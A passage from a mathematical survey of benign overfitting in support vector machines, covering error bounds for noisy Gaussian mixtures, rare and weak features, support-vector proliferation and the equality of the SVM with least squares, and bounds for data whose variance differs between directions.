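The bound on ‖w_t‖ replaces the length of a sum of vectors with the sum of their lengths. The two are equal when the vectors point the same way, but the rest of the proof depends on the vectors being nearly perpendicular. For n perpendicular vectors of length √p, the sum has length √(np), while the sum of the lengths is n√p. The proof therefore overestimates ‖w‖ by a factor of about √n, and because the exponent contains the square of μ·w/‖w‖, the bound loses a factor of about n in the exponent.

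In the first column of the earlier table, the true ratio for the plain average is 2.45, and the clean error is 0.7%. Bounding ‖w‖ by the sum of lengths gives a ratio of only 0.25, which would correspond to a clean error of 40%.

The proof already contains what it needs to avoid the loss. Let a_k be the sum of αℓ_k over all steps so far, so that w_t = Σ a_k u_k, and let a = Σ a_k. Expanding the square gives

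‖w_t‖² = Σ a_k²‖u_k‖² + Σ_{i≠j} a_i a_j (u_i·u_j) ≤ c₁p Σ a_k² + c₁M a².

The losses stay within a factor 4c₁² of each other at every step, so the a_k do too, and Σ a_k² is at most 4c₁²a²/n. Assumption (A.3) makes M at most a small multiple of p/n. Both terms are then at most a constant times (p/n)a², while μ·w_t is still at least ‖μ‖²a/4. Hence

μ·w/‖w‖ ≥ c‖μ‖²√(n/p), and R(w) ≤ η + exp( −c n‖μ‖⁴/p ),

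under the same assumptions and against the same adversary. The signal now has to satisfy only ‖μ‖² ≫ √(p/n), as for the plain average. Running the estimates in the other direction shows that μ·w/‖w‖ is also at most a constant times ‖μ‖²√(n/p). For Gaussian scatter the new exponent is therefore correct up to its constant.

In *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution*, Tsigler, Chamon and colleagues (2025) obtained the same extra √n for Gaussian data with randomly flipped labels. They used the formula for the minimum-norm interpolator, which applies because (A.3) makes every training example a support vector. Cao, Gu and Belkin's bound, for scatter whose variance differs between directions, also has n in its exponent.

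### Useful features that are rare and weak

Chatterji and Long's main application is a model that David Donoho and Jiashun Jin proposed for data like gene measurements. Researchers measure thousands of features because they cannot say in advance which will be useful. *Feature selection by Higher Criticism thresholding* (2008) describes the useful ones as rare, meaning that only a small fraction of the p features differ between the classes, and weak, meaning that √n times the difference is a modest number such as 2 to 4. In the notation used here, s coordinates of μ equal γ, the others are zero, and Σ = I. Then ‖μ‖² = γ²s, and the theorem becomes

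R(w) ≤ η + exp( −cγ⁴s²/p ).

The same bound holds for binary features, where s of the coordinates agree with the true label with probability 1/2 + γ and the rest are fair coin flips. Here ‖μ‖² is 4γ²s, and the factor of 4 only changes the constant c.

The exponent contains s²/p because the features act like voters. The useful votes add up in proportion to s, while the random votes mostly cancel and leave a remainder of order √p. For the yes/no model without label noise, Helmbold and Long (2012) prove in *On the Necessity of Irrelevant Variables* that a majority vote over p features, s of them useful, errs with probability at most exp(−2γ²s²/p). If the direction of each feature must first be estimated from about 1/γ² examples, the error is still at most about exp(−γ²s²/p). The SVM exponent with the factor n restored, nγ⁴s²/p, matches this at n = 1/γ², up to the constant. The published exponent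 is smaller than the majority-vote exponent by a factor of γ², which makes the bound much looser when the features are weak.

For growing problems, let γ and δ be constants, p = n^(2+ρ) and s = n^(1+λ), with ρ and λ positive. Assumption (A.3) holds for large n if ρ > λ, and the bound is

η + exp( −c n^(2λ−ρ) ),

so the error approaches η if λ < ρ < 2λ. Take ρ = 1 and λ = 3/4. At n = 100 there are a million features, of which about 3,160 are useful, and the excess falls like exp(−c√n). The fraction of useful features tends to zero as n grows. Restoring the factor n changes the exponent to n^(1+2λ−ρ), and the condition ρ < 2λ relaxes to ρ < 1 + 2λ.

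A classifier can do this well even when it points in a quite different direction from μ. In the worked example, w makes an angle of about 76 degrees with μ and still gets only 0.7% of true labels wrong. Chatterji and Long call this a "wisdom of the crowds" effect. If 100 experts are each independently right with probability 3/4, a majority vote is still over 95% accurate after someone reverses the votes of 25 of them.

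### Jin's threshold

Jin proved in 2009 that classification can be impossible when useful features are too rare and weak. As Chatterji and Long summarise it, no method can learn in the noiseless model when n is constant and s is at most of order √p. Their own bound, with n and γ constant, tends to η as p grows whenever s = p^β with β > 1/2. So the SVM succeeds arbitrarily close to the threshold, even though it does no feature selection.

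"Impossible" needs some care at s = √p itself. The ratio μ·w/‖w‖ for the plain average is then about γ²√n at every p, so the average does better than guessing, but its error stays at a fixed level. *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (2014), a survey that Jin co-wrote, gives the fuller picture. Let n = p^θ, s = p^(1−ϑ) and √n·γ = √(2r log p). Define ρ*(b) as 0 for b up to 1/2, as b − 1/2 from there to 3/4, and as (1 − √(1−b))² above that. If

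r < (1 − θ) ρ*( ϑ/(1 − θ) ),

the error of every trained classifier tends to at least 1/2. If r is above this boundary, a classifier that first discards features with small scores has error tending to zero. *Multiclass Classification with Rare Useful Features* (2026) finds the same boundary for any fixed number of classes. A different one appears when the number of classes grows like the logarithm of the number of features.

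The boundary is zero when ϑ < (1 − θ)/2, that is, when s exceeds √(np) by a power of p. Any r > 0 is then enough, and the SVM's exponent nγ⁴s²/p tends to infinity, so the SVM is as good as any method in this sense. When s is smaller than √(np) by a power of p, the exponent tends to zero and the SVM's error on Gaussian data tends to 1/2, but feature selection still works if r is above the boundary.

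An example with clean labels illustrates the gap. Suppose n = 100, p = 1,000,000, s = 250 and γ = 0.3. The plain average, which the SVM closely resembles here, has a ratio of 0.22 and errs about 41% of the time. Another classifier scores each feature by its average signed value times √n, keeps those with scores beyond ±4, and lets them vote with equal weight. It keeps about 40 useful features and 63 useless ones, and errs about 12% of the time.

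Most of the features that pass the filter are useless, and a stricter filter would not help much. Helmbold and Long proved that any algorithm that chooses features of which, on average, at least a fraction λ are useful has error at least λ/4 in settings where more inclusive voting has error tending to zero. Fitting every label with the SVM is the most inclusive approach, and it works much better on problems with many weak features than on problems with a few moderately strong ones.

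### The simulations

Chatterji and Long trained maximum-margin classifiers on the yes/no model with n = 100 and averaged the results over 500 draws of the data. They flipped 10% of the labels, except in the experiment with 5% noise mentioned earlier, and the training error was again zero in every run they plotted against p.

With 50 useful features and p rising from 100 to 3,000, the test error for γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.3 first dips and then rises slowly. The dip resembles the "double descent" that other work on overfitting found just past p = n. The slow rise agrees with the theorem, because μ stays fixed as useless features are added. With p fixed at 500, raising s from 100 to 500 lowers the error for every γ Chatterji and Long tried.

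The last experiment tests Jin's threshold. It keeps γ at 0.1 and lets s grow with p:

| Useful features | Reported test error as p grows | Error of the plain average at p = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| s = √p (55 at p = 3,000) | stays constant | about 40% |
| s = p^0.55 (82) | approaches the Bayes risk | about 36% |
| s = p^0.65 (182) | approaches the Bayes risk | about 23% |

The last column applies the averaging formula from the worked example, with the 10% noise included. The SVM's error should be no lower, since averaging is close to the best a method without feature selection can do here. The curves may head towards 10%, but at p = 3,000 they must still be well above it. For s = p^0.55, the averaging ratio grows only like p^0.05, or about 19% from p = 100 to p = 3,000. I think these runs show that the error behaves differently on the two sides of the threshold, but not that the SVM nearly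 reaches the Bayes risk at these sizes.

None of the runs satisfies the theorem's assumptions, since n² log n is about 46,000 for n = 100, even before multiplying by the constant C. They are still useful because they suggest that the SVM behaves as the theorem predicts in much lower dimension.

### How far the theorem reaches

The noise limit η ≤ 1/C is strict. The paper's concentration step gives c₁ of at least 10, so the loss ratio may be as large as 400. The proof then allows at most about one wrong label in 3,200, compared with one in ten in the simulations. The limit comes from the constant in the loss ratio, which is crude because the SVM weights in the worked example differed by only 16% between right and wrong labels. Frei and colleagues track the ratio more carefully and allow η up to 0.49 for random flips.

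The other constants are just as impractical. With the printed constants, guaranteeing a clean error of 5% for n = 100 would take more than ten trillion dimensions. The theorem is useful for understanding how error scales with ‖μ‖ and p, but not for predicting the error of a particular classifier.

Chatterji and Long suspect that the n² requirement can be weakened, and they identify the loss-ratio lemma as the obstacle. Like Frei and colleagues' orthogonality condition, the lemma allows for the worst case, in which all the interference pushes in the same direction.

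The restriction on variances is more serious because it excludes data with a few strong directions and many weak ones, which is common in practice. Both classes must also have the same scatter, though Chatterji and Long expect this condition to be easy to drop. The coordinates of q must be independent, and some limit on dependence is unavoidable. Helmbold and Long note that a block of perfectly correlated useless features, about as numerous as the useful ones, would outweigh the useful votes. When each feature depends on at most r others, their voting bound still holds with its exponent divided by r + 1.

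## When the support vector machine equals least squares

Chatterji and Long had no closed formula for the SVM, because nobody knows in advance which examples will be support vectors. Given the support vectors, the solution is the minimum-norm interpolator of those examples, but solving the SVM includes finding them, and n examples have 2ⁿ subsets. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) describes the SVM as a search over subsets of the training data.

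When every training example is a support vector, an event known as *support-vector proliferation*, the SVM is the least-squares solution Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, and there is no need to search for the support vectors. This cannot happen in low dimension unless n is tiny. *Support vector machines and Radon's theorem* (2020) shows that, for points in p dimensions without special alignments, an SVM with an intercept has at most p + 1 support vectors, so at most three in the plane.

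### A sign condition from the dual problem

Attach a multiplier a_i ≥ 0 to each constraint y_i (w·x_i) ≥ 1. Minimising over w gives w = Σ a_i y_i x_i, and leaves the *dual problem*

maximise Σ a_i − ½‖Σ a_i y_i x_i‖² subject to a_i ≥ 0 for all i.

Let β_i = a_i y_i and let K = XXᵀ, the n × n matrix of inner products between examples. The dual problem becomes

maximise y·β − ½ βᵀKβ subject to y_i β_i ≥ 0 for all i.

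Without the constraints, the dual objective is maximized at β = K⁻¹y, the coefficients of the minimum-norm interpolator. If every entry of K⁻¹y has the same sign as its label, this β also satisfies the constraints, so it solves the dual problem. Every multiplier is then positive, which means every margin constraint holds with equality (*complementary slackness*) and every example lies on the margin.

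The converse holds too. If every example lies on the margin, the SVM solution fits every label exactly, and it is the shortest vector that does so. Its coefficients are therefore K⁻¹y, and none of them can have the wrong sign. So, apart from borderline cases with a zero entry, the SVM equals least squares exactly when

y_i (K⁻¹y)_i > 0 for every i.

Two points in the plane are enough to show both outcomes. The first point is (1, 0) with label +1, and the second has label −1.

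| | Second point at (−0.5, −1) | Second point at (−2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| K⁻¹y | (0.75, −0.5) | (3, 1) |
| Signs match the labels | yes | no |
| Least-squares w | (1, 0.5) | (1, −1) |
| SVM w | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| Signed score of the second point under the SVM | 1 | 2 |

In the right-hand column, the SVM solution w = (1, 0) gives the second point a signed score of 2. Least squares must lower that score to exactly 1, which requires giving the second point a coefficient with the opposite sign to its label.

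Muthukumar and colleagues first noticed proliferation in plots of a toy problem and then proved that it is typical for Gaussian inputs with mean zero and covariance Σ. With probability at least 1 − 2/n, the sign condition holds for all 2ⁿ possible labellings at once if

tr(Σ) ≥ 72 ( ‖Σ‖_F · n√(ln n) + ‖Σ‖ · n√n · ln n + 1 ).

For Σ = I and a single labelling that does not depend on the inputs, they needed only

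p > 10 n ln n + n − 1,

with the same probability. At n = 100 and Σ = I, the condition for all labellings requires about 240 million dimensions, while the condition for a fixed labelling requires about 4,700.

### Predicting each example from the others

Hsu and colleagues found an equivalent condition that is easier to analyse. Let w₋ᵢ be the minimum-norm interpolator of the other n − 1 examples. The formula for the inverse of a block matrix gives

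(K⁻¹y)_i = ( y_i − w₋ᵢ·x_i ) / d_i,

where d_i is the squared distance from x_i to the span of the other inputs. Since d_i is positive, the sign condition is the same as

y_i (w₋ᵢ·x_i) < 1 for every i.

We call the left-hand side the *held-out score* of example i. The SVM equals least squares exactly when every held-out score is below 1. In the two-point example, fitting only the first point gives w = (1, 0), so the second point's held-out score is 0.5 in the left column and 2 in the right.

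The advantage of this form is that w₋ᵢ does not depend on x_i. Suppose that the labels are fixed and that the features are independent and sub-Gaussian after rescaling. Given the other examples, w₋ᵢ·x_i is then a weighted sum of independent terms, and its variance satisfies

w₋ᵢᵀΣw₋ᵢ ≤ ‖Σ‖·‖w₋ᵢ‖² ≤ 2n‖Σ‖/tr(Σ) = 2n/r(Σ).

The second inequality holds with high probability when r(Σ) is a large multiple of n, because the eigenvalues of K are then all close to tr(Σ). By Hoeffding's inequality, one held-out score reaches 1 with probability at most 2exp(−c·r(Σ)/n). Summing this bound over the n examples shows that proliferation is likely once r(Σ) is at least a constant times n log n, the sufficient condition that Hsu and colleagues proved. As a partial converse, they proved that proliferation fails with constant probability for isotropic Gaussian inputs if p is only of order n.

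The new condition is much closer to simulation results than the condition for all labellings. Muthukumar and colleagues trained SVMs on 529 examples with 12,167 Gaussian features, of which 23 had a larger variance than the rest. Every example became a support vector once the 23 strong features accounted for less than about 1.2% of the total variance. The condition for all labellings cannot hold here whatever the variances, because it needs far more than n² ≈ 280,000 features. The new condition, r(Σ) ≥ n ln n with the unknown constant set to 1, holds when the strong features account for up to about 0.7% of the total variance.

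Still, a requirement of order n² is unavoidable if the condition must hold for all labellings. With isotropic inputs, if every example j other than i has the label y_i·sign(x_i·x_j), then all of them push the held-out score of x_i in the same direction. That score is about Σ|x_i·x_j|/p ≈ 0.8n/√p, which stays above 1 until p reaches about 0.64n². For a labelling unrelated to the inputs, these contributions mostly cancel. Tsigler and colleagues point out that Chatterji and Long's proof, which allows for the worst case, implies proliferation, although the proof never uses that fact.

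### The threshold at 2n log n

For isotropic Gaussian inputs and fixed labels, the held-out score is exactly normal given the other examples, with variance ‖w₋ᵢ‖² ≈ n/(p − n). The largest of n independent normal variables is typically about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. So the largest held-out score should fall below 1 once (n/p)·2 ln n drops below about 1, which happens at p ≈ 2n ln n.

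Ardeshir and colleagues proved that this is the right threshold. As n grows, the probability of proliferation tends to 0 if p = (2 − ε)n ln n and to 1 if p = (2 + ε)n ln n, for any fixed small ε > 0. The partial converse of Hsu and colleagues missed the logarithm because it considered only one held-out score, which often exceeds 1 only when p is of order n. To use the largest score, Ardeshir and colleagues had to handle the dependence between scores. They singled out m examples and considered the part of each one's score that comes from the other n − m. Given those other examples, the m parts are independent and approximately normal, so their maximum behaves like that of independent normal variables.

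The following table estimates the probabilities for n = 100 by treating the 100 held-out scores as independent.

| p | Chance that a given held-out score exceeds 1 | Chance that all 100 examples are support vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7.7% | below 0.1% |
| 500 | 2.2% | 11% |
| 700 | 0.7% | 50% |
| 921 (= 2n ln n) | 0.2% | 82% |
| 1,050 | 0.1% | 91% |

At this size the midpoint is about a quarter below 2n ln n, and the relative gap closes slowly as n grows. The probability also rises fairly gradually with p. Ardeshir and colleagues proved that the range of p over which it goes from 10% to 90% has width at most of order n√(log n), and left open whether this bound is sharp. The method behind the table gives a width of about 5.4n at n = 100 and 5.7n at n = 1,000, which suggests the true width is of order n. Their simulations fit n√(log n), but √(log n) grows by only 7% between n = 50 and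 n = 90, two of the sizes they plot, so it is hard to distinguish the two rates from these simulations.

Their lower bound also covers features with unequal variances. Proliferation has probability at most δ if R(Σ) is below a small constant times n log n, provided that n is large enough, r(Σ) ≥ Cn log(1/δ) and r(Σ)² ≥ C·n·R(Σ). The last requirement rules out a single dominant direction. Together with the upper bound of Hsu and colleagues, this shows that the threshold is of order n log n for isotropic data. The upper bound uses r and the lower bound uses R, so there is a gap between the bounds when r and R differ. For the earlier covariance with a single strong direction, where r is 101 and R is about 5,100, neither theorem shows whether proliferation is likely at n = 100.

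Ardeshir and colleagues then checked by simulation whether the threshold depends on the distribution of the features. They drew independent features from six distributions, including discrete, biased and heavy-tailed ones, set half the labels to +1, and ran 400 trials for each combination of n and p. All six showed a sharp change near p = 2n ln n. A statistical model in which the distributions differ only by corrections that shrink like 1/√n fitted the results, while a model with no differences did not. This supports a universal threshold for independent features, but the simulations did not test dependent ones.

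### Kernels, structured features and other losses

The toy problem that started this work had 32 regularly spaced points on a line, 10% of them with wrong labels. Its 16,384 Fourier features were dependent because they were all sines and cosines of the same number, and the k-th feature had variance k^(−m). Muthukumar and colleagues found that every point was a support vector for m below 2. At m = 1.5, r(Σ) is only about 2.6, far less than n = 32, so proliferation on data this regular does not require a large effective rank.

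*New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs* (Kaushik, McRae and colleagues, 2023) studies kernel SVMs, where a kernel function k(x_i, x_j) replaces the inner product x_i·x_j. The matrix K then contains kernel values, and the held-out condition has the same form. One theorem covers bounded, dependent features such as Fourier features, and another sharpens the earlier condition for independent sub-Gaussian features. The paper also replaces arbitrary labels with a probability model for the label given the input.

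Held-out scores depend on how predictable the labels are. Suppose the fit to the other examples gives a prediction at x_i close to the average label there. If labels are flipped at random with rate η, this average is 1 − 2η times the true label, so a correctly labelled example has a held-out score near 1 − 2η and a flipped one has a negative score. Both scores are below 1, so label noise makes support vector proliferation easier.

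The SVM and least squares solutions can differ when a few directions dominate the variance. Statisticians who hold n fixed while p grows had already derived a closed formula for the SVM from the fact that the rescaled examples settle at the corners of a simplex. Nakayama (2026) proved in *Asymptotic Properties of Support Vector Machines in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings* that this simplex geometry fails if single directions carry a fixed share of the variance.

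Exact equality is also more than most purposes need, since the risk depends only on the direction of w. Lai and Muthukumar (2023), in *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions*, bounded the distance between the normalised limit of gradient descent and the normalised least-squares solution by a constant times

max{ √(n/R(Σ)), n/r(Σ) }

for independent sub-Gaussian features. No log n appears. The logarithm in the exact threshold comes from the single largest held-out score, and a few scores slightly above 1 barely turn w.

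Their bound applies to a broad family of convex losses, including the logistic loss. For losses with an exponential tail, the classifier has exactly the least-squares direction if and only if the sign condition holds. A loss whose tail falls like a power of the score gives exactly that direction only if y is an eigenvector of K, which is almost never true for random data. The choice of loss therefore matters little when p is much larger than n but can matter a good deal otherwise.

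Whether proliferation occurs also depends on the norm. An SVM and an interpolator can be defined to minimise the ℓ1 norm Σ|w_j| instead of the length of w, as people do to obtain sparse weights. Ardeshir and colleagues give a geometric condition for general ℓp norms with p strictly between 1 and ∞. Proliferation occurs when the closest point to the origin on the flat plane through the points y_i x_i, measured in the dual norm, lies inside the convex hull of those points. In the Euclidean two-point example, the plane is the line through (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), and its closest point to the origin is (0.8, 0.4), which lies between them. If the second point is (2, 1) instead, the closest point is (0.5, −0.5), which lies outside the segment.

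For the ℓ1 norm, they conjecture that the threshold grows faster than n log n. In their experiments, the ℓ1 version needed far more dimensions than the Euclidean one, and the transition looked less sharp. The data do not exclude a threshold exponential in n.

### More than two classes

Wang, Muthukumar and Thrampoulidis (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Multiclass Classification*, extended the equality to k classes. The classifier has one weight vector w_c per class and predicts the class with the largest w_c·x. Gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, the multiclass version of the logistic loss, converges in direction to the multiclass SVM, which solves

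minimise Σ_c ‖w_c‖² subject to (w_{y_i} − w_c)·x_i ≥ 1 for every i and every c ≠ y_i.

For each class c, let z_c be the vector with entry 1 − 1/k for examples in class c and −1/k for the others. The condition is that, for every class c, each entry of K⁻¹z_c has the same sign as the matching entry of z_c. When this holds, all n(k − 1) constraints hold with equality, and w_c·x_i equals the i-th entry of z_c.

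The values 1 − 1/k and −1/k follow from a symmetry. Adding the same vector to every w_c changes no constraint, so the shortest solution has Σ w_c = 0, and the k scores of any example sum to zero. If all of an example's constraints are tight, the k − 1 incorrect classes each have score t and the correct class has score t + 1, so t = −1/k. Least squares on labels coded as 0 and 1 differs from this solution only by a vector common to all classes, so it makes the same predictions. For k = 2 the condition reduces to the binary one. Lai and Muthukumar later showed that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

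With isotropic Gaussian inputs and labels drawn from a multinomial logistic model, Wang and colleagues proved that the condition holds with high probability if

p > 10 k² n log(√k·n) + n − 1.

More classes make equality harder because the target for a wrong class is only −1/k, where k is the number of classes, so a little interference is enough to reverse a sign. In simulations with 1,000 features and three to six classes, the curves for different k nearly coincided when plotted against k²n log(√k·n)/p.

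For k Gaussian clusters with means of equal length ‖μ‖ and equal class probabilities, the requirements are

p > C k³ n log(kn) and p > C k^1.5 n^1.5 ‖μ‖.

A strong signal can prevent support vector proliferation. With two classes centered at ±μ and clean labels, the average held-out score is about n‖μ‖²/(p + n‖μ‖²), which approaches 1 as the signal grows. When the signal is strong, this average falls short of 1 by about p/(n‖μ‖²), and the scores have standard deviation about 1/‖μ‖. The scores therefore stay below 1, as proliferation requires, only if p exceeds n‖μ‖, up to a logarithmic factor. This agrees with the conjecture of Wang and colleagues that their condition is too strict by a factor of √n.

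### A formula, but no promise of accuracy

Proliferation is useful because it replaces an optimisation problem with an explicit vector. Hashimoto and colleagues, for instance, use the held-out condition to show that the maximum-margin classifier in their mixture model is the least-squares solution, which they then analyse. Proliferation does not guarantee that the solution predicts well, even on plain Gaussian inputs. The condition of Muthukumar and colleagues ensures proliferation for all labellings, including coin-flip labels, which no classifier can predict better than chance.

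High accuracy can even occur with fewer support vectors. Wang and colleagues ran four-class simulations with n = 40 and p between 50 and 1,200. When the class means had large norms, the test error fell quickly to zero as p grew, while the proportion of support vectors rose slowly. When the norms were small, support vectors proliferated early and the error fell slowly.

An older explanation is that SVMs generalise because they have few support vectors. Removing an example that is not a support vector leaves the SVM unchanged, so the SVM trained on the other examples still classifies it correctly. Errors on left-out examples can therefore occur only at support vectors, and the expected risk after training on n examples is at most the expected number of support vectors among n + 1, divided by n + 1. Under support vector proliferation, every example is likely to be a support vector, so this bound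 is close to 1 and gives no useful guarantee.

The argument is valid, but it counts every support vector as a possible error. Proliferation only requires each held-out score to be below 1, whereas a mistake requires a score of 0 or less. An example with a score between 0 and 1 is therefore a support vector that a classifier trained on the other examples labels correctly. In the worked example with 100,000 dimensions, all 100 examples are support vectors, yet the 90 correctly labelled ones have held-out scores of about 0.08, nearly all of them positive.

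## Cao, Gu and Belkin's bound when variance differs between directions

Chatterji and Long's bound depends on the scatter only through p. Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, replaced p with quantities that depend on the eigenvalues of Σ, showing how the spread of variance over directions affects the error. But they assumed that every recorded label is correct.

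### Noise without wrong labels

The model is the two-class mixture x = yμ + z, with scatter z = VΛ^(1/2)u. The columns of V are the eigenvectors of the covariance Σ of z, Λ is the diagonal matrix of the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of Σ, and u has independent coordinates with mean zero, variance one and bounded sub-Gaussian norm.

Even when every label is correct, the problem is noisy because the two clouds overlap. For Gaussian scatter the best rule is the sign of (Σ⁻¹μ)·x, which errs with probability Φ(−√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ)). With Σ = I and ‖μ‖ = 2 that is 2.3%, so about 23 of every 1,000 training examples lie on the wrong side of the best boundary. An interpolating classifier still fits their labels. Cao and colleagues therefore consider any model with a positive Bayes risk suitable for studying benign overfitting. The error from overlap shrinks as ‖μ‖ grows, whereas label flips keep the Bayes risk at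 η or above however far apart the classes are.

### The theorem and its three sources of error

Write ‖μ‖_Σ for √(μᵀΣμ), which is ‖μ‖ times the standard deviation of the scatter along μ. Suppose that, for a large enough constant C,

tr(Σ) ≥ C max( n√n·‖Σ‖, n‖Σ‖_F, n√(log n)·‖μ‖_Σ ) and ‖μ‖² ≥ C‖μ‖_Σ.

Then, with probability at least 1 − 1/n over the training set, the SVM solution satisfies

R(w) ≤ exp( −C′n‖μ‖⁴ / ( n‖μ‖_Σ² + ‖Σ‖_F² + n‖Σ‖² ) ).

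The condition on tr(Σ) makes every training example a support vector. The condition on ‖μ‖ excludes only cases where the bound is useless, because the exponent there is at most a constant.

The plain average explains the denominator. Let w̄ = (1/n) Σ y_i x_i = μ + z̄, where z̄ is an average of n independent scatter vectors and has covariance Σ/n. Then μ·w̄ is about ‖μ‖², and the score of a fresh example has variance w̄ᵀΣw̄, which is about μᵀΣμ + z̄ᵀΣz̄. After dividing the denominator by n, each part has a simple meaning:

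- ‖μ‖_Σ² is the scatter of fresh examples along μ. It would remain even if we knew μ exactly.
- ‖Σ‖_F²/n is the expected value of z̄ᵀΣz̄, the cost of having to estimate μ from n examples.
- ‖Σ‖² is an allowance for unlucky training sets, in which z̄ is unusually long in a strong direction.

That allowance is larger than it needs to be. Minsker and colleagues proved a bound with ‖Σ‖² log(1/δ)/n in its place, where δ is the probability that the bound fails. With δ = e^(−cn), their bound has the same form as Cao and colleagues' but a failure probability much smaller than 1/n. With δ = 1/n, the new term is no larger than ‖Σ‖_F²/n whenever ‖Σ‖_F² is at least ‖Σ‖² log n.

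### How the proof works

For any w with μ·w > 0, Hoeffding's inequality gives

R(w) ≤ exp( −c(μ·w)²/(wᵀΣw) ).

Chatterji and Long used ‖w‖² instead of wᵀΣw, but ‖w‖² overstates the noise when much of w lies in low-variance directions. The remaining step is to compute μ·w and wᵀΣw, which is possible because the SVM and least squares give the same w here.

*Equality with least squares.* Cao and colleagues check the sign condition y_i(K⁻¹y)_i > 0 from the previous section. Each entry involves the product of two different vectors with an inverse matrix M, while bounds on eigenvalues control only expressions of the form aᵀMa. They bridge the gap with the polarization identity

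aᵀMb = ¼(a + b)ᵀM(a + b) − ¼(a − b)ᵀM(a − b).

A direct use of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality would lose a factor of √n.

*The Gram matrix.* Let Z be the matrix whose rows are the scatter vectors, so that X = yμᵀ + Z, and let A = ZZᵀ and ν = Zμ. Then

K = XXᵀ = A + ‖μ‖²yyᵀ + yνᵀ + νyᵀ.

The matrix A differs from tr(Σ)·I by at most a constant times n‖Σ‖ + √n‖Σ‖_F, which is small compared with tr(Σ). Everything else has rank at most two, so K has an explicit inverse in terms of A⁻¹. Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, had derived the formula. With s = yᵀA⁻¹y, t = νᵀA⁻¹ν, h = yᵀA⁻¹ν and D = s(‖μ‖² − t) + (1 + h)², it becomes

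K⁻¹y = (1/D) A⁻¹( (1 + h)y − sν ).

*The two quantities.* Substituting this into w = XᵀK⁻¹y gives

μ·w = ( s(‖μ‖² − t) + h(1 + h) )/D,
w = (s/D)μ + ZᵀK⁻¹y.

Since A is close to tr(Σ)·I, s is about n/tr(Σ). The assumptions keep t below ‖μ‖²/2 and make h too small to cancel the signal. Hence, up to constants,

μ·w ≥ n‖μ‖² / (D·tr(Σ)),
wᵀΣw ≤ ( n²‖μ‖_Σ² + n‖Σ‖_F² + n²‖Σ‖² ) / (D·tr(Σ))².

D and tr(Σ) cancel in the ratio (μ·w)²/(wᵀΣw), which gives the theorem. The total variance tr(Σ) therefore appears in the assumptions but not in the bound. Many low-variance directions can make the training points nearly perpendicular while adding little to ‖Σ‖_F.

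Since sν is short compared with y, the SVM again points almost the same way as the plain average.

### Two regimes when all directions have equal variance

For Σ = I the assumptions become p ≥ C max( n², n√(log n)·‖μ‖ ) and ‖μ‖ ≥ C, and the bound is

R(w) ≤ exp( −C′n‖μ‖⁴/(n‖μ‖² + p) ).

The bound's behaviour changes at ‖μ‖² ≈ p/n. If the signal is weaker, the exponent is about n‖μ‖⁴/p, and the error comes mainly from the difficulty of estimating μ. If the signal is stronger, the exponent is about ‖μ‖², the same order as the ‖μ‖²/2 in the Bayes risk. More examples then help little, because the classifier already matches one that knows μ, up to the constant in the exponent. Chatterji and Long's assumptions cover only the weak-signal regime.

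Under these assumptions, however, the error is already tiny at the crossover, where the bound is at most exp(−cn) because p/n is at least Cn. With n = 100 and p = 100,000, the crossover is at ‖μ‖² = 1,000, where the averaging formula gives an error of about 10⁻¹¹⁰. The strong-signal regime matters more in practice when the variances are unequal, because ‖Σ‖_F² can then be far smaller than p.

Margins also become informative beyond the crossover. The formulas above give a squared margin of about p/n + ‖μ‖², so the quantity Γ in the margin bound of Larsen and Schalburg is about (p + n‖μ‖²)/(p + ‖μ‖²). For weak signals, Γ is close to 1 and the bound is vacuous. For strong signals, Γ can grow as large as n, but the bound falls only roughly like 1/Γ, so it still misses the exponential decay.

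The theorem limits ‖μ‖ from above, since tr(Σ) must exceed Cn√(log n)·‖μ‖_Σ, but larger ‖μ‖ does no harm when the labels are correct. Hashimoto and colleagues handle very strong signals by geometry. Let M be the length of the longest scatter vector. The direction of μ separates the data with margin at least ‖μ‖ − M, so the unit vector v along the SVM solution must do as well:

‖μ‖ − M ≤ v·(μ + y_i z_i) ≤ v·μ + M.

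Hence v·μ ≥ ‖μ‖ − 2M, so once ‖μ‖ is a large multiple of M, w points close to μ whether or not it equals the least-squares solution. The argument does not require sub-Gaussian tails. With only a few finite moments, the error is at most of order ‖Σ‖/‖μ‖², a much slower rate than the exponential one.

### Lower bounds, and how close the SVM gets to the best rule

For Gaussian scatter, Cao and colleagues proved under the same assumptions that

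- if n‖μ‖_Σ² ≥ C(‖Σ‖_F² + n‖Σ‖²), then R(w) ≥ C″ exp( −C‴‖μ‖⁴/‖μ‖_Σ² );
- if ‖Σ‖_F² ≥ Cn(‖μ‖_Σ² + ‖Σ‖²), then R(w) ≥ C″ exp( −C‴n‖μ‖⁴/‖Σ‖_F² ).

Both lower bounds match the upper bound up to the constant in the exponent, so the true error could be, for example, the square of the upper bound. The proof requires one source of error to dominate, because it bounds wᵀΣw from below by subtracting one contribution from the other. Neither bound covers the case where n‖Σ‖² is the largest term in the denominator.

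No other method does better in the worst case. Minsker and colleagues fix the largest eigenvalue ‖Σ‖ and the ratio ρ = ‖Σ‖_F²/‖Σ‖², and require ‖μ‖² to be at least Δ²‖Σ‖. For any classifier, some μ and Σ meeting these conditions give an expected error of at least C exp( −cΔ⁴/(Δ² + ρ/n) ). The plain average achieves this rate.

For a particular Σ, the SVM can still do much worse than the Bayes rule. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, μᵀΣ⁻¹μ is at least ‖μ‖⁴/‖μ‖_Σ², with equality when μ is an eigenvector of Σ. Suppose half of the directions have variance 1, the other half have variance 0.01, and μ has equal coordinates. The Bayes rule gives more weight to the low-variance directions, while the SVM weights all directions equally. Here μᵀΣ⁻¹μ is 50.5‖μ‖² and ‖μ‖⁴/‖μ‖_Σ² is about 2‖μ‖², so the SVM's exponent is about 25 times smaller than the Bayes exponent, even if the SVM estimates μ perfectly.

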